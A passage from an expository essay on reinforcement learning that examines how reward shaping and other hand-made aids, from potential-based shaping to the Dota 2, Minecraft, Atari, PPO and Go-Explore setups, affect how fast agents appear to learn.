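Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, asked how much harm the leftover term does if the designer keeps it. For tasks with a goal, they proved that shaping preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within the time limit H, and concluded that designers of such tasks can ignore the bias. But the theorem does not cover policies that miss the goal, such as one that goes back and forth until time runs out.

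For other tasks, they derived a time limit long enough to keep the best policy the best:

H > log_γ [ (V₁ − V₂) / (Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ)) ]

V₁ and V₂ are the average returns of the best and second-best policies, Φ_max is the highest potential and R_max is the highest reward for one step. If γ is 0.99, R_max is 1, Φ_max is 100 and V₁ − V₂ is 1, episodes of about 530 steps are enough. If V₁ − V₂ is 0.01, episodes need about 990 steps. Designers rarely know V₁ − V₂, so setting the final potential to zero is usually simpler.

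### Shaping as a head start

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping doesn't change the task, but it doesn't make learning speeds comparable. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that this shaping is equivalent to changing the agent's initial Q-value estimates.

The proof compares two agents that use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken by a fraction α of the error

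r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose one agent receives shaping rewards, while another receives none but the designer adds Φ(s) to all its initial estimates for each state s. In the three-state example, if the shaped agent's estimates all start at zero, its error when it first moves from A to B is 0.34, the shaping reward. The other agent starts with estimates of 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B, so its error for the same move is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2, which is also 0.34.

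Wiewiora showed by induction that the errors remain equal for as long as the two agents have the same experiences, so their estimates for a state differ by Φ(s) for every action. Most methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. One example is to take the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one otherwise. With such a method, the two agents have the same probability of choosing each action.

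The result applies to a fixed potential, and it covers Q-learning and several related algorithms. Canonaco and colleagues found a counterpart for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. These methods often subtract a baseline, an estimate of the return expected from each state, to make their updates less noisy. Potential-based shaping is equivalent to using Φ as the baseline, so the agent can start with a good baseline instead of learning one from its own samples.

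The guarantee means that a shaped agent has not learned a different task. But the shaping still gives the agent a head start, so its speed may come from the designer.

Wiewiora points out that an agent's initial estimates strongly affect how long it takes to find a goal. If they are too low, the search can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. In tasks without randomness, optimistic estimates keep the time polynomial.

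### A constant that decides whether learning works

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how sensitive shaping is to the initial Q-values. They gave an agent the best possible potential, V\*, in a 25 × 25 grid. The agent learned the route quickly when its initial Q-values were 0, but did not converge in 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1.

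With V\* as the potential, the best action in each state earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less. If the agent's value estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try all of them, possibly many times. If they start at −1, even a poor action can turn out better than estimated, and the agent keeps repeating the first one it tries.

Nobody can easily set the initial Q-values of a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. They add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final ones, which adds b to the reward for every step except the last. Their formula for the shift is

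b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

where Q_init is the initial Q-value and r is the usual reward per step. If each step costs 1 and the Q-values start at zero, b is 1 and cancels the cost. The shift contains no information about where the goal is.

They tested several shifts in a grid, using a potential based on distance to the goal, which is a perfect guide in an empty grid. When the bare reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, only the shift given by the formula led to the best policy within 250,000 steps, whether the initial Q-values were −1, 0 or 1.

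When each step gave a reward of −1 instead, the formula again gave the only shift that worked, but some of the five runs failed completely. With γ at 0.95, this shift lowers the potentials by about 20. Since the potential returns to zero when an episode stops, the agent gets a large reward then, even if the time limit stopped it far from the goal. Some agents kept returning to a place where time had once run out. Grześ's rule ensures that shaping doesn't change the best policy, but here it helped trap the agent in a bad one during training.

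Müller and Kudenko also trained DQN, which uses a neural network, on two standard control tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, earning 1 per step, and the potential increased as the pole became more upright. Shifts of zero or below sped up learning compared with no shaping, while positive shifts kept the score near zero. In Mountain Car, the agent must rock a car up a hill, losing 1 per step, and the potential was the car's speed. Only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1 gave the best policies, as the formula predicts. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

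These experiments changed only a constant, not the designer's advice about which states are better. A paired run can therefore show a large benefit, no benefit or serious harm from essentially the same knowledge. If researchers tried several constants before choosing one, the samples used in those trials also contributed to the result.

Even a sensible potential can give the wrong signal. With γ at 0.99, an agent in a state with a potential of 0.9 must raise it by more than about 0.009 to earn a positive shaping reward. A smaller increase earns a negative one. Müller and Kudenko reduced this problem by making the potential grow exponentially, so that the required improvement no longer depends on the current potential.

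### Potentials from a vision-language model

Writing a potential still takes knowledge of the task. Müller and Kudenko's later paper, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), gets that knowledge from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text. During training, the method gives the model pairs of images from the agent's attempts and a short description of the goal, and asks which image is closer to the goal. A second network learns from the answers to score each image. The method maps these scores to a range from 0 to 0.9, just below the reward of 1 for success, and uses them as the potential. The guarantee still holds as the potential changes with new answers, but Wiewiora's equivalence is no longer exact.

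The researchers tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs per condition. They trained the agents with SAC and scored each one by its discounted return on the sparse reward. To check the model's answers, they gave it 10,000 image pairs per task. Always choosing the image in the same position would have been right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct answers | Result compared with the sparse reward |
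|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Use a light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |

With the sparse reward alone, agents that found the goal by chance learned quickly, but many never found it. With the potential added, all runs on the button and window tasks came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps. On the button task, they reached that level faster than agents with the hand-made dense reward, which was not potential-based. On the door and drawer tasks, agents with the potential did not do as well as those with the hand-made reward.

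The comparison with RL-VLM-F is the most relevant to the theorem. This earlier method also learns a score from a vision-language model's answers, but uses it as a reward. The researchers added the sparse reward to RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair. It did about as well as the potential on the window and microwave tasks, but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. The model's mistakes can change the best policy when its scores are used as the reward, but can only slow learning when the scores form a potential.

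To measure that slowdown, the researchers replaced the model on the door task with a program that knew the right answers but gave a fixed share of wrong ones. Over 20 runs per setting, agents generally learned faster with more accurate answers, with a clear gain from 60% accuracy upwards. Agents whose guide was usually wrong started more slowly than those with the sparse reward, but they still learned the task, even when every answer was wrong. Accuracy is a poor predictor of learning across tasks. The model's answers were most accurate on two of the kitchen tasks (microwave, burner and light switch), but agents learned the kitchen tasks more slowly and less reliably than the button and window tasks.

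The method uses information from a model in place of the designer's knowledge. This reduces the number of samples the agent needs but requires computation to run the model. Counting only the agent's samples leaves out that computation and the model's training.

### Shaping without the guarantee

Many shaped rewards in applied work are not potential-based. Booth, Knox and colleagues write that experts typically design dense rewards by trial and error. Often the designer has a measure of progress that would make a reasonable potential, but gives it to the agent directly as a reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares the two forms on a locomotion task, explains that direct shaping rewards the current value of the potential Φ, while the potential-based form rewards improvement in it.

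Popov and colleagues use the direct kind of reward. The arm earns at least 0.25 for every step it holds the brick in the air, so 100 steps of holding are worth at least 25 before discounting. If the same 0.25 were a potential and γ were 0.99, the arm would gain about 0.25 once, when it lifted the brick, and then lose 0.0025 for each further step of holding. Flipping the brick to exploit the faulty height measure would also bring only a temporary gain, which the arm would lose by the end of the episode.

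Designers may still have reason to prefer a direct reward. The simulated arm that Cheng and colleagues trained with SAC struggled even with potential-based shaping, and Müller and Kudenko's results show that such shaping can easily fail when the potential is badly shifted. A direct reward may also be good enough if the designer checks the trained agent on the task metric, as Popov and colleagues did by counting stacked bricks. But a direct reward comes with no guarantee, so that check is the only evidence that the agent has learned the intended task.

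## What happens when the same agent is trained without shaped rewards?

Evaluating an agent on the task metric shows whether it learned the task, but not how much reward shaping sped up its learning. Measuring that requires training the same agent with and without shaped rewards, which is expensive, and few of the best-known projects have tried it. OpenAI tried it twice, both times on Dota 2.

### Dota 2 on wins and losses alone

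In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI began with a simpler one-on-one version. Its agent trained on a shaped reward with terms for kills and last hits (landing the final blow on a unit, which earns gold). In a separate experiment, OpenAI (2018) rewarded the agent only for winning or losing.

Without shaped rewards, the agent learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress flattened somewhat midway through training. It reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating calculated from game results, which OpenAI equated with semi-professional players. The best shaped agent reached 90. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) equates a difference of about 8.3 points with an 80% chance of winning. If these earlier ratings of 70 and 90 used the same scale, the shaped agent would win about 97% of games between the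 two.

The slowdown is better evidence than the gap in ratings, which may only reflect extra training for the best agent. OpenAI listed the hardware for the win-only run (4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics cards) but not for the best agent.

OpenAI presented the experiment as a pleasant surprise because a reward for winning was enough to produce a strong player. That is a fair claim about what the algorithm can learn. But the algorithm needs about ten times as many samples without shaping, so the shaped agent's sample count doesn't measure the algorithm's own efficiency.

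One term in the shaped reward turned out to be unnecessary, given enough training time. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach its one-against-one agent creep blocking, a trick in which good players stand in front of their own side's computer-controlled soldiers to slow them down. Later, a team member left a two-against-two agent training while he went on holiday, and it learned to creep block without that reward. Because this happened by accident and with a different agent, it doesn't show how much training time the special reward had saved.

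### The help behind OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the five-a-side system, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Berner and colleagues wanted it to win, but trained it on a much more detailed reward. These are some of the terms:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
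| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward. Every term except the one for winning shrinks by 40% for each ten minutes of play, because heroes get stronger and would otherwise earn most of their reward late in the game. A hero who gains 1,000 gold in the opening minutes receives a reward of nearly 6, which is more than the reward for winning.

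Two further steps adjust the reward for a game with ten players. The first subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the two teams can't both gain from the same game. The second, a setting called team spirit, controls how much of the reward teammates share. In small runs, heroes that shared no reward learned fastest at first, but sharing half the reward soon worked better.

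Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping and acknowledged that the method's guarantees do not apply to it. They wrote the reward at the start of the project, using the team's knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards.

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment that rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. It reached a TrueSkill of 155, far above the rating of about 100 for a hand-written program that can beat beginners. Shaped runs at a similar scale passed 175, and the version that beat the world champions was rated 254. They described the increase in samples needed without shaping as large but did not quantify it. After watching games, they thought the win-only agent was weak in the opening and good at coordinating fights near the end. This would be expected if credit assignment were the difficulty, because the opening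 moves are furthest from the result.

The win-only agent also had a longer horizon, one hour instead of 180 seconds, so the two runs differed in more than their rewards. This change was hard to avoid because a game lasts about 45 minutes. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win at the end is worth about 0.0000003 of its value at the start, compared with about 0.47 with a horizon of one hour. Keeping the same discount factor would have made the comparison cleaner, but the only reward the agent could get would have had almost no effect on its training.

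OpenAI Five had other help besides the reward. Scripts chose the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities, decided which items to keep at hand, and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. During training, the designers also randomised the health of a powerful monster called Roshan, so that weak agents could sometimes beat it and learn that it was worth attacking.

The penalty for being in the wrong lane had a similar purpose. At one stage the agents moved around as a group of five, which won fights but gave up the gold elsewhere on the map. The designers began assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving. They learned that this aid had little benefit only when they later trained agents with and without the lane assignments.

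Berner and colleagues left most of the others untested. They never removed the scripts, although they thought the agent might eventually have played better without them. Doing so carried a risk, because an agent given control of a new action sometimes quickly learned never to use it. They also didn't train a full-scale agent on wins alone, which is understandable, since even a clean repeat of the full training with the shaped reward took two months. So we don't know whether the win-only agent would eventually have caught up, or how either agent would have managed its own shopping.

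### Why game results were enough for Go and chess

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were rewarded only for winning, and they became the strongest players of their games at the time. In Dota 2, by contrast, the same kind of reward looks like a severe handicap. AlphaZero received no reward for intermediate gains such as capturing a queen or surrounding territory. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it began with random play, knowing only the rules, and reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

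Self-play is part of the explanation. The agent in the 20-choice lock almost never succeeds at first, so it has nothing to learn from, whereas a beginner who plays Go against an equally bad beginner wins about half the time. The opponent improves along with the player, so the results stay informative. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero improved slightly in each round of training, which raised the quality of the games it learned from.

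The other part is search. For any position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The network then trains to predict both the move the search chose and the eventual winner. Every position therefore provides a training signal, even though the reward arrives only once a game. Search partly replaces a shaped reward in this way, without anyone having to define what a good position looks like.

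OpenAI Five also learned by self-play, playing 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions. This probably helps explain why the win-only runs worked at all. But it did not use search, and its games lasted about 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

Self-play and lookahead search don't transfer easily to a robot stacking bricks. The robot has no equally skilled opponent to keep its success rate near half, and search requires an accurate model of what each action will do. AlphaZero's model was the rules of the game, so it also started with knowledge, though of how the game works rather than how to win.

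AlphaZero also needed many samples. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that it took about 20 million training games to reach superhuman chess and 44 million to beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time. At 80 moves a game, the first figure is about 1.6 billion moves, not counting those examined only during search. Training took only four hours because DeepMind ran an enormous number of games in parallel. Without a shaped AlphaZero for comparison, nobody knows how many of those games a reward for capturing pieces would have saved, or whether it would have taught the program bad habits.

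### Twelve steps to a diamond

Researchers often cite Minecraft as a success for sparse rewards. Players dig up blocks and turn them into tools, and a diamond comes near the end of a long chain of tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. The paper describes DreamerV3 as "the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch", using the same settings as on more than 150 other tasks.

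"From scratch" here means without recordings of people playing. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* reports that the agent found diamonds "without being shown how to play". Both descriptions are accurate, but the agent was also rewarded for things other than finding diamonds, which a reader could easily miss.

In each episode, the agent received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Blocks also broke faster than in the normal game, where a player has to hold down one button for many steps in a row to break them. An agent that picks its actions partly at random will rarely do that.

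This reward is sparse, since the agent receives it at most 12 times in an episode of many thousands of steps. If the task is to find a diamond, the reward is also shaped, because 11 of the 12 milestones lead to the diamond. A reward can therefore be sparse and still be shaped, just as a game score can be dense without being shaped. The milestones resemble a reward for each correct choice in the lock, except that the agent may need hundreds of actions to get from one milestone to the next.

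The 12 rewards specify which items the agent should get but not how to get them, so it still has to find iron underground, working from images. Other algorithms trained on the same rewards get the same help, so comparing them with DreamerV3 is fair. But the result does not show that DreamerV3 could find a diamond if it were rewarded only for diamonds. Training the same agent both ways would test this, and I would not expect it to do well with the diamond reward alone.

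*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a later version, Dreamer 4, which first learns from recordings of human play and then improves by practising inside its learned model. At test time, a sequence of prompts leads it through the intermediate tasks towards the diamond. The designers' knowledge of the route is now in the prompts and the recordings as well as in any reward.

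### Recent comparisons that disagree

Smaller tasks are cheap enough to train on both ways, and several papers from 2026 have done so. Their results differ a good deal.

Removing shaped rewards had the mildest effect on the crystal-turning agent in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, which learned more slowly without feedback on each move but ended up just as good. The dense reward was based on how much each move reduced the angle to the target, as a share of the starting angle, and was smaller for later moves. The result held across five training runs per reward. The sparse reward may have been enough because the task is fairly forgiving. The agent has up to 50 moves per attempt, each turning the crystal up to 10 degrees around each of two axes, and anything within 5 degrees of the target counts as a success. The comparison also used a cubic crystal, which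 has several equivalent targets, so an untrained agent has a reasonable chance of hitting one by luck.

Aydın (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on Item-Compatibility Graphs for One-Dimensional Bin Packing*, found that shaping made the final agent worse. The task is to pack items of different weights into as few bins as possible. The agent starts with every item in its own bin and merges two bins at a time until no two fit together. It earns a reward of 1 for each merge. Since each merge removes one bin, this reward is dense but adds no guidance beyond the task.

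The shaped version added a bonus for creating full bins. For two bins with loads a and b and a capacity of C, the bonus was 2ab/C², which is the amount by which the merge raises the sum of the squared fill levels. Aydın trained an agent on each reward and tested both on 1,615 standard problems, measuring how many more bins they used than the best known solution:

| Problems | Reward per merge | With shaping |
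|---|---|---|
| Falkenauer T (three items fill each bin exactly) | 11.88% | 10.47% |
| Scholl 1 | 0.51% | 2.58% |
| Hard28 | 1.21% | 5.49% |
| All nine families | 2.31% | 3.81% |

Shaping helped on Falkenauer T and hurt on the other eight families. The shaped agent found the best known solution to 342 problems, compared with 729 for the unshaped agent. Overall, the shaped agent did worse than a simple rule that sorts the items by weight and puts each one in the first bin with room. That rule had a gap of 2.66%.

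Aydın explains that the bonus favours tight packing early on, which helps only when the items happen to suit it. The bonus also rewards the agent for finishing with some very full bins. Aydın calls it potential-based, but future rewards are not discounted here, so the guarantee for such bonuses requires the potential to be zero when the episode ends, and the sum of squared fill levels is not zero then.

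That bonus can outweigh an extra bin. In an invented example, 100 bins that are each 80% full have a sum of squares of 64. The same load could fill 59 bins almost completely and leave 42 just over half full, for a sum of about 69. The second packing uses one more bin and loses one merge, but it scores about 4 points higher under the shaped reward. The lower score may therefore come partly from training on a slightly different task. Chance may also have contributed, since Aydın used a single training seed.

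Aydın also tried a sparse reward, which was zero until the end and then minus the number of bins. This reward has exactly the same objective as the reward per merge, so any difference in results comes from the timing of the feedback. On 20 of the Falkenauer T problems, the timing made very little difference. The agent used 22.80 bins on average with the sparse reward and 22.65 with the reward per merge.

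Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, found the largest differences. They mainly studied a coding agent that writes a policy after reading the environment's source code, but also trained standard algorithms on dense-reward and sparse-reward versions of several tasks, with three runs for each.

Four of the tasks were battles from SMAC, a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II in which each unit acts on its own view of the fight. The dense reward pays for damage and kills as well as for the result, and the sparse one pays only for the result. An algorithm called QMIX trained on each for about 2 million steps:

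| Battle | Wins with dense reward | Wins with sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight marines against nine | 95% | 0% |
| Three stalkers against five zealots | 70% | 0% |
| Eight mixed units against nine | 6% | 0% |
| Corridor | 0% | 0% |

QMIX trained against the game's built-in program at a fixed, high difficulty, rather than against itself as AlphaZero did. An untrained agent could therefore lose every battle and learn nothing from the results.

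In DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid benchmark, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Normally it earns a reward only at the goal. Zhang and colleagues shaped the reward with a potential that rises as the agent approaches the key, then the door, then the goal. The DQN algorithm succeeded in 12% of attempts with shaping and in none without it. Switching to DreamerV3 raised the success rate on this task far more than shaping did. It reached 80% on the original sparse reward after about 400,000 steps, whereas DQN trained for 10 million.

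Results on LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, are harder to interpret. The sparse version gives a reward of 100 for a landing, −100 for a crash and 0 if time runs out. In wind, the algorithm PPO averaged 148 on the dense reward and −19 on the sparse one, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the two returns are not directly comparable. The −19 means that crashes outnumbered landings by about 19 in every 100 attempts, so the agent landed at most 41% of the time. The 148 can't be converted into a landing rate because it includes rewards for approaching the ground in the right way.

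Their sparse version also drops the penalty for using fuel. If saving fuel is part of the task, removing that penalty changes the goal as well as the guidance. The same problem is larger for walking robots, whose rewards typically combine a term for moving at the requested speed with penalties for high motor forces, jerky movements and slipping feet. Some of these terms help the robot learn to walk, and others describe the kind of walking that people want. A robot trained on speed alone might learn sooner but walk in a way that would wreck its motors. A fair paired run would have to remove only the terms that guide learning, and score both robots on speed, energy use and wear.

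### Speed, final level or neither

These cases can be hard to tell apart, because an agent that learns slowly and an agent that will never learn look the same until they have trained for long enough.

| Task | What shaping changed |
|---|---|
| Crystal alignment | Speed only |
| Dota 2, one against one | Speed, and possibly the final level |
| Dota 2, five against five | Speed, and possibly the final level |
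| Bin packing | Final level, mostly for the worse |
| SMAC, three of the four battles | Success within 2 million steps |
| SMAC, corridor | Nothing visible |
| DoorKey with DQN | Success within 10 million steps, but only slightly |
| LunarLander | Unclear, because the scores are on different scales |

Go, chess and Minecraft are missing from the table because they have no paired run.

When OpenAI trained its one-against-one Dota agent with a reward only for winning, the agent's progress flattened midway and then picked up again. If OpenAI had stopped training during the flat stretch, the experiment would have looked like evidence that a win-only reward leads to a weak player.

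The SMAC results reveal little about sample efficiency, even though they look the most dramatic. With the dense reward, QMIX first won 80% of the battles of eight marines against nine after about 491,000 steps. The sparse runs stopped at about 2 million steps without a win in the final tests, so they would have needed at least four times as many samples to reach 80%. For the stalkers and zealots, the dense runs took about 1.6 million steps to reach 80%, and the same calculation gives a ratio of at least 1.2. The true ratios could be in the thousands, as they are for the lock, but showing that would require much longer sparse runs.

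## Which other hand-made aids affect how fast an agent appears to learn?

A paired run measures the effect of shaping only if the rest of the training setup stays the same. Designers also choose where episodes start and end, what the agent observes and which actions it can take, and each choice can change S, the number of samples the agent needs. OpenAI Five, for example, used scripts to buy items.

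An aid can fairly count as part of the algorithm if researchers can apply it to a new task without knowing anything about that task, because everyone who uses the algorithm can then get the same benefit. Other aids depend on knowledge of one task, and researchers have to redesign them for the next one. A low S that depends on these aids is weak evidence about the algorithm.

### Clipped rewards and lost lives on Atari

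Most agents don't train on exactly the score that each Atari game provides, so the benchmark is less free of hand-made aids than it looks. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reviewed how researchers used the standard set of 60 games and found many differences in method that researchers ignored when comparing results.

DQN clips every reward to −1, 0 or 1. Point scales vary enormously between games, so clipping allows the same training parameters to work for all of them. This aid is general because it requires no knowledge of any game, but it changes the objective, since an item worth 10 points now counts as much as one worth 1,000.

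During training, DQN's episodes also ended whenever the player lost a life, although it was scored on whole games. An agent that loses one life of several can keep scoring, so it may be slow to learn that dying is bad. Ending the episode cuts off all later reward, which makes the loss obvious. Machado and colleagues cite evidence that ending episodes this way can also hurt performance. They recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because the number of lives is game-specific information.

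Another common aid is frame skipping, which repeats each action the agent chooses for four or five frames, so the agent makes fewer decisions. With a skip of four, the 18 million frames that Irpan estimated for Rainbow amount to 4.5 million decisions, so a paper that counts decisions can seem to report a fourfold gain over one that counts frames. Machado and colleagues want researchers to count the skipped frames too.

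Machado and colleagues also warn that if researchers choose an algorithm's settings using the same games they report results on, the settings may suit only those games. They recommend tuning on a few games and testing on the rest.

Their last concern is that the original Atari console had no source of randomness, so an agent can get a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses. They proposed "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it has just chosen.

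### Starts, falls and actions in simulated walking

Simulated robots give designers more freedom than Atari games do. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) changed one part of a walking task at a time and trained the TD3 algorithm ten times on each version.

By default, these robots start every episode in almost the same pose. Reda and colleagues widened the range of starting poses, up to the full range of every joint. These are the average scores for a two-legged walker:

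| Share of joint range used for test starts | Trained on the same starts | Trained on the default start |
|---|---|---|
| Default start | 2,459 | 2,459 |
| 30% | 2,359 | 644 |
| 50% | 1,793 | 199 |
| 100% | 585 | 10 |

Most of the robots learned faster and reached a higher final score with a narrow start. But the walker that trained this way had learned to walk only from one pose, which is an easier task. A simulated cheetah was an exception, doing about equally well on wide starts whether it had trained on narrow or wide ones. Reda and colleagues think this is because the cheetah settles into similar positions after falling.

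Most of the robots' episodes end if the robot falls, and all end by step 1,000. A fallen robot can expect no more reward, whereas one that runs out of time could have kept walking. If the algorithm treats both endings as final, it learns to expect no further reward even when a robot is running well at step 1,000. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field. When Reda and colleagues made TD3 keep its estimate of future reward at the time limit, scores improved significantly, especially for the two robots that reached the limit most often.

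That correction is a general aid, because it only requires a record of why the episode ended. Ending an episode when the robot falls is task-specific, because someone has to define a fall for each robot.

The choice of actions also affects learning speed. An agent can set the torque at each joint directly, or choose target angles and leave a simple controller to work out the torques. Target angles often led to faster learning at first, but sometimes to a lower final score. They also made it easy to stand still, which earned the agent a bonus for staying upright. To get the two-legged walker past this, Reda and colleagues needed a second aid, which was to train it first for 180,000 steps from more varied starting poses.

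Repeating actions helped some robots and hurt others. The hopper and the two-legged walker learned best when they chose a new action at every step, the four-legged ant when it repeated each action twice, and the humanoid when it repeated each one three or four times. Using the same number of repeats for every robot would be a general aid, but choosing the best number for each robot uses knowledge of the task and takes trials to find.

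Designers can also build help into the environment. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) used a simple reward for moving forward but designed varied terrain and obstacles for training. The agents learned to run, jump, crouch and turn without any reward for doing so.

### The details that made PPO look better

General aids can also mislead if only one side of a comparison has them. PPO, one of the most widely used algorithms in deep reinforcement learning, refines an older one called TRPO. Both are designed to limit how much the policy changes in one update. PPO does this by clipping its objective, which removes any further gain from changing an action's probability beyond a set limit. Researchers widely credited this clipping for PPO's better results.

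Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely described or left out. The code rescales rewards and observations, for instance, initialises the network's weights differently, and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. To separate these details from the algorithm, they trained PPO and TRPO with and without them, using at least 80 agents for each average:

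| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Hopper, the implementation details raised PPO's score by 17% and TRPO's by 21%, while switching from TRPO to PPO changed the score by at most 5%. On Humanoid, TRPO with these details beat PPO, the newer algorithm.

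They also trained PPO without its clipping but with the best combination of details they could find. This version matched full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d it scored 2,867, 13% lower. The *Survey* nevertheless reports that the two perform indistinguishably. This version and the improved TRPO also had a slight advantage, because their details were chosen by search while PPO used the standard set.

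Engstrom and colleagues lacked the computing power to test all nine details individually, so they tested only four, which did not include reward clipping. Rescaling rewards, initialising the weights differently and lowering the learning rate all had significant effects. Their scores also measure performance at the end of training, not S.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from such work that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". That seems right for these details, which work on any task and with any algorithm of this family. But a researcher who compares PPO with these details to TRPO without them will credit PPO's clipping with gains that came mostly from the details.

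### Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known dispute over aids concerns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to explore dozens of rooms full of hazards, and rewards are so rare that ordinary algorithms usually fail to leave the first room. The best earlier algorithm had averaged 11,347 points. In *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced an average above 400,000.

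Go-Explore first builds an archive of the places it has reached, called cells, and the best route to each. It picks a cell, returns to it, takes random actions from there and adds any new cells to the archive. This stage uses no neural network. A network then learns to play by imitating the best routes, with some randomness added so that it can't just memorise them.

The results depend heavily on what counts as a cell. In the version without domain knowledge, a cell is the screen shrunk to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels. In the other version, the researchers defined cells by the character's position, the room, the level and the number of keys, which they wrote code to read from the screen. In both versions, the final network's only input is the screen.

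| Measure | Shrunken screen | Domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms found while exploring | 37 | 238 |
| Score with a random delay at the start | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Same networks tested with sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| Networks trained and tested with sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |

Domain knowledge multiplied the score by 13 and halved the number of steps spent exploring. Its effect was larger on Pitfall, another hard Atari game, where Go-Explore found all 255 rooms with domain knowledge but only 22 rooms and no reward with the shrunken screen.

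Lehman and colleagues called this knowledge minimal and easy to obtain, and reported results with and without it. But it gave the algorithm information about which features of the game matter for exploration. In *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, Gallouédec and Dellandréa describe the original Go-Explore as relying on strong domain knowledge, and replace its cells with a representation that the agent learns. Even the shrunken screen may suit Montezuma's Revenge particularly well. Critics pointed out that most of what changes on the screen is the character's position, so the small image roughly maps where the character is.

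Go-Explore had another aid in both versions. To return to a cell, it loaded a saved game instead of playing its way back. It solved the first level 45 times faster this way than by replaying the route. Even replaying works only because the game is deterministic, meaning the same actions always lead to the same place.

Many researchers objected to this. Sticky actions were meant to stop algorithms from exploiting determinism, and Go-Explore had neither trained nor tested with them. The rival algorithms had to explore the game while it was random. Some critics compared Go-Explore to exhaustive search on an easier problem.

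Lehman and colleagues replied that they had followed an older convention, in which the only randomness is a delay of up to 30 steps at the start. They then tested the networks with sticky actions, and later used sticky actions in the imitation stage. The scores fell but stayed well above the old record. They also argued that simulators are available for many real problems, and that deterministic training doesn't matter if the resulting robot works reliably. They proposed separate benchmarks for randomness only in testing and for randomness in both training and testing. They accepted that the earlier algorithm still held the record for the second, harder kind.

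This is a reasonable answer if the claim is that the game can be solved, but the comparison of learning speeds is still unfair because the earlier algorithms could not load saved games. A later paper, *First return, then explore* (2020), reports an average score of 1,731,645 with domain knowledge, 150 times the previous record. That factor includes the effect of the domain knowledge, and the 35,410 from the shrunken screen was only about three times the old record.

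### Exploration bonuses beyond one game

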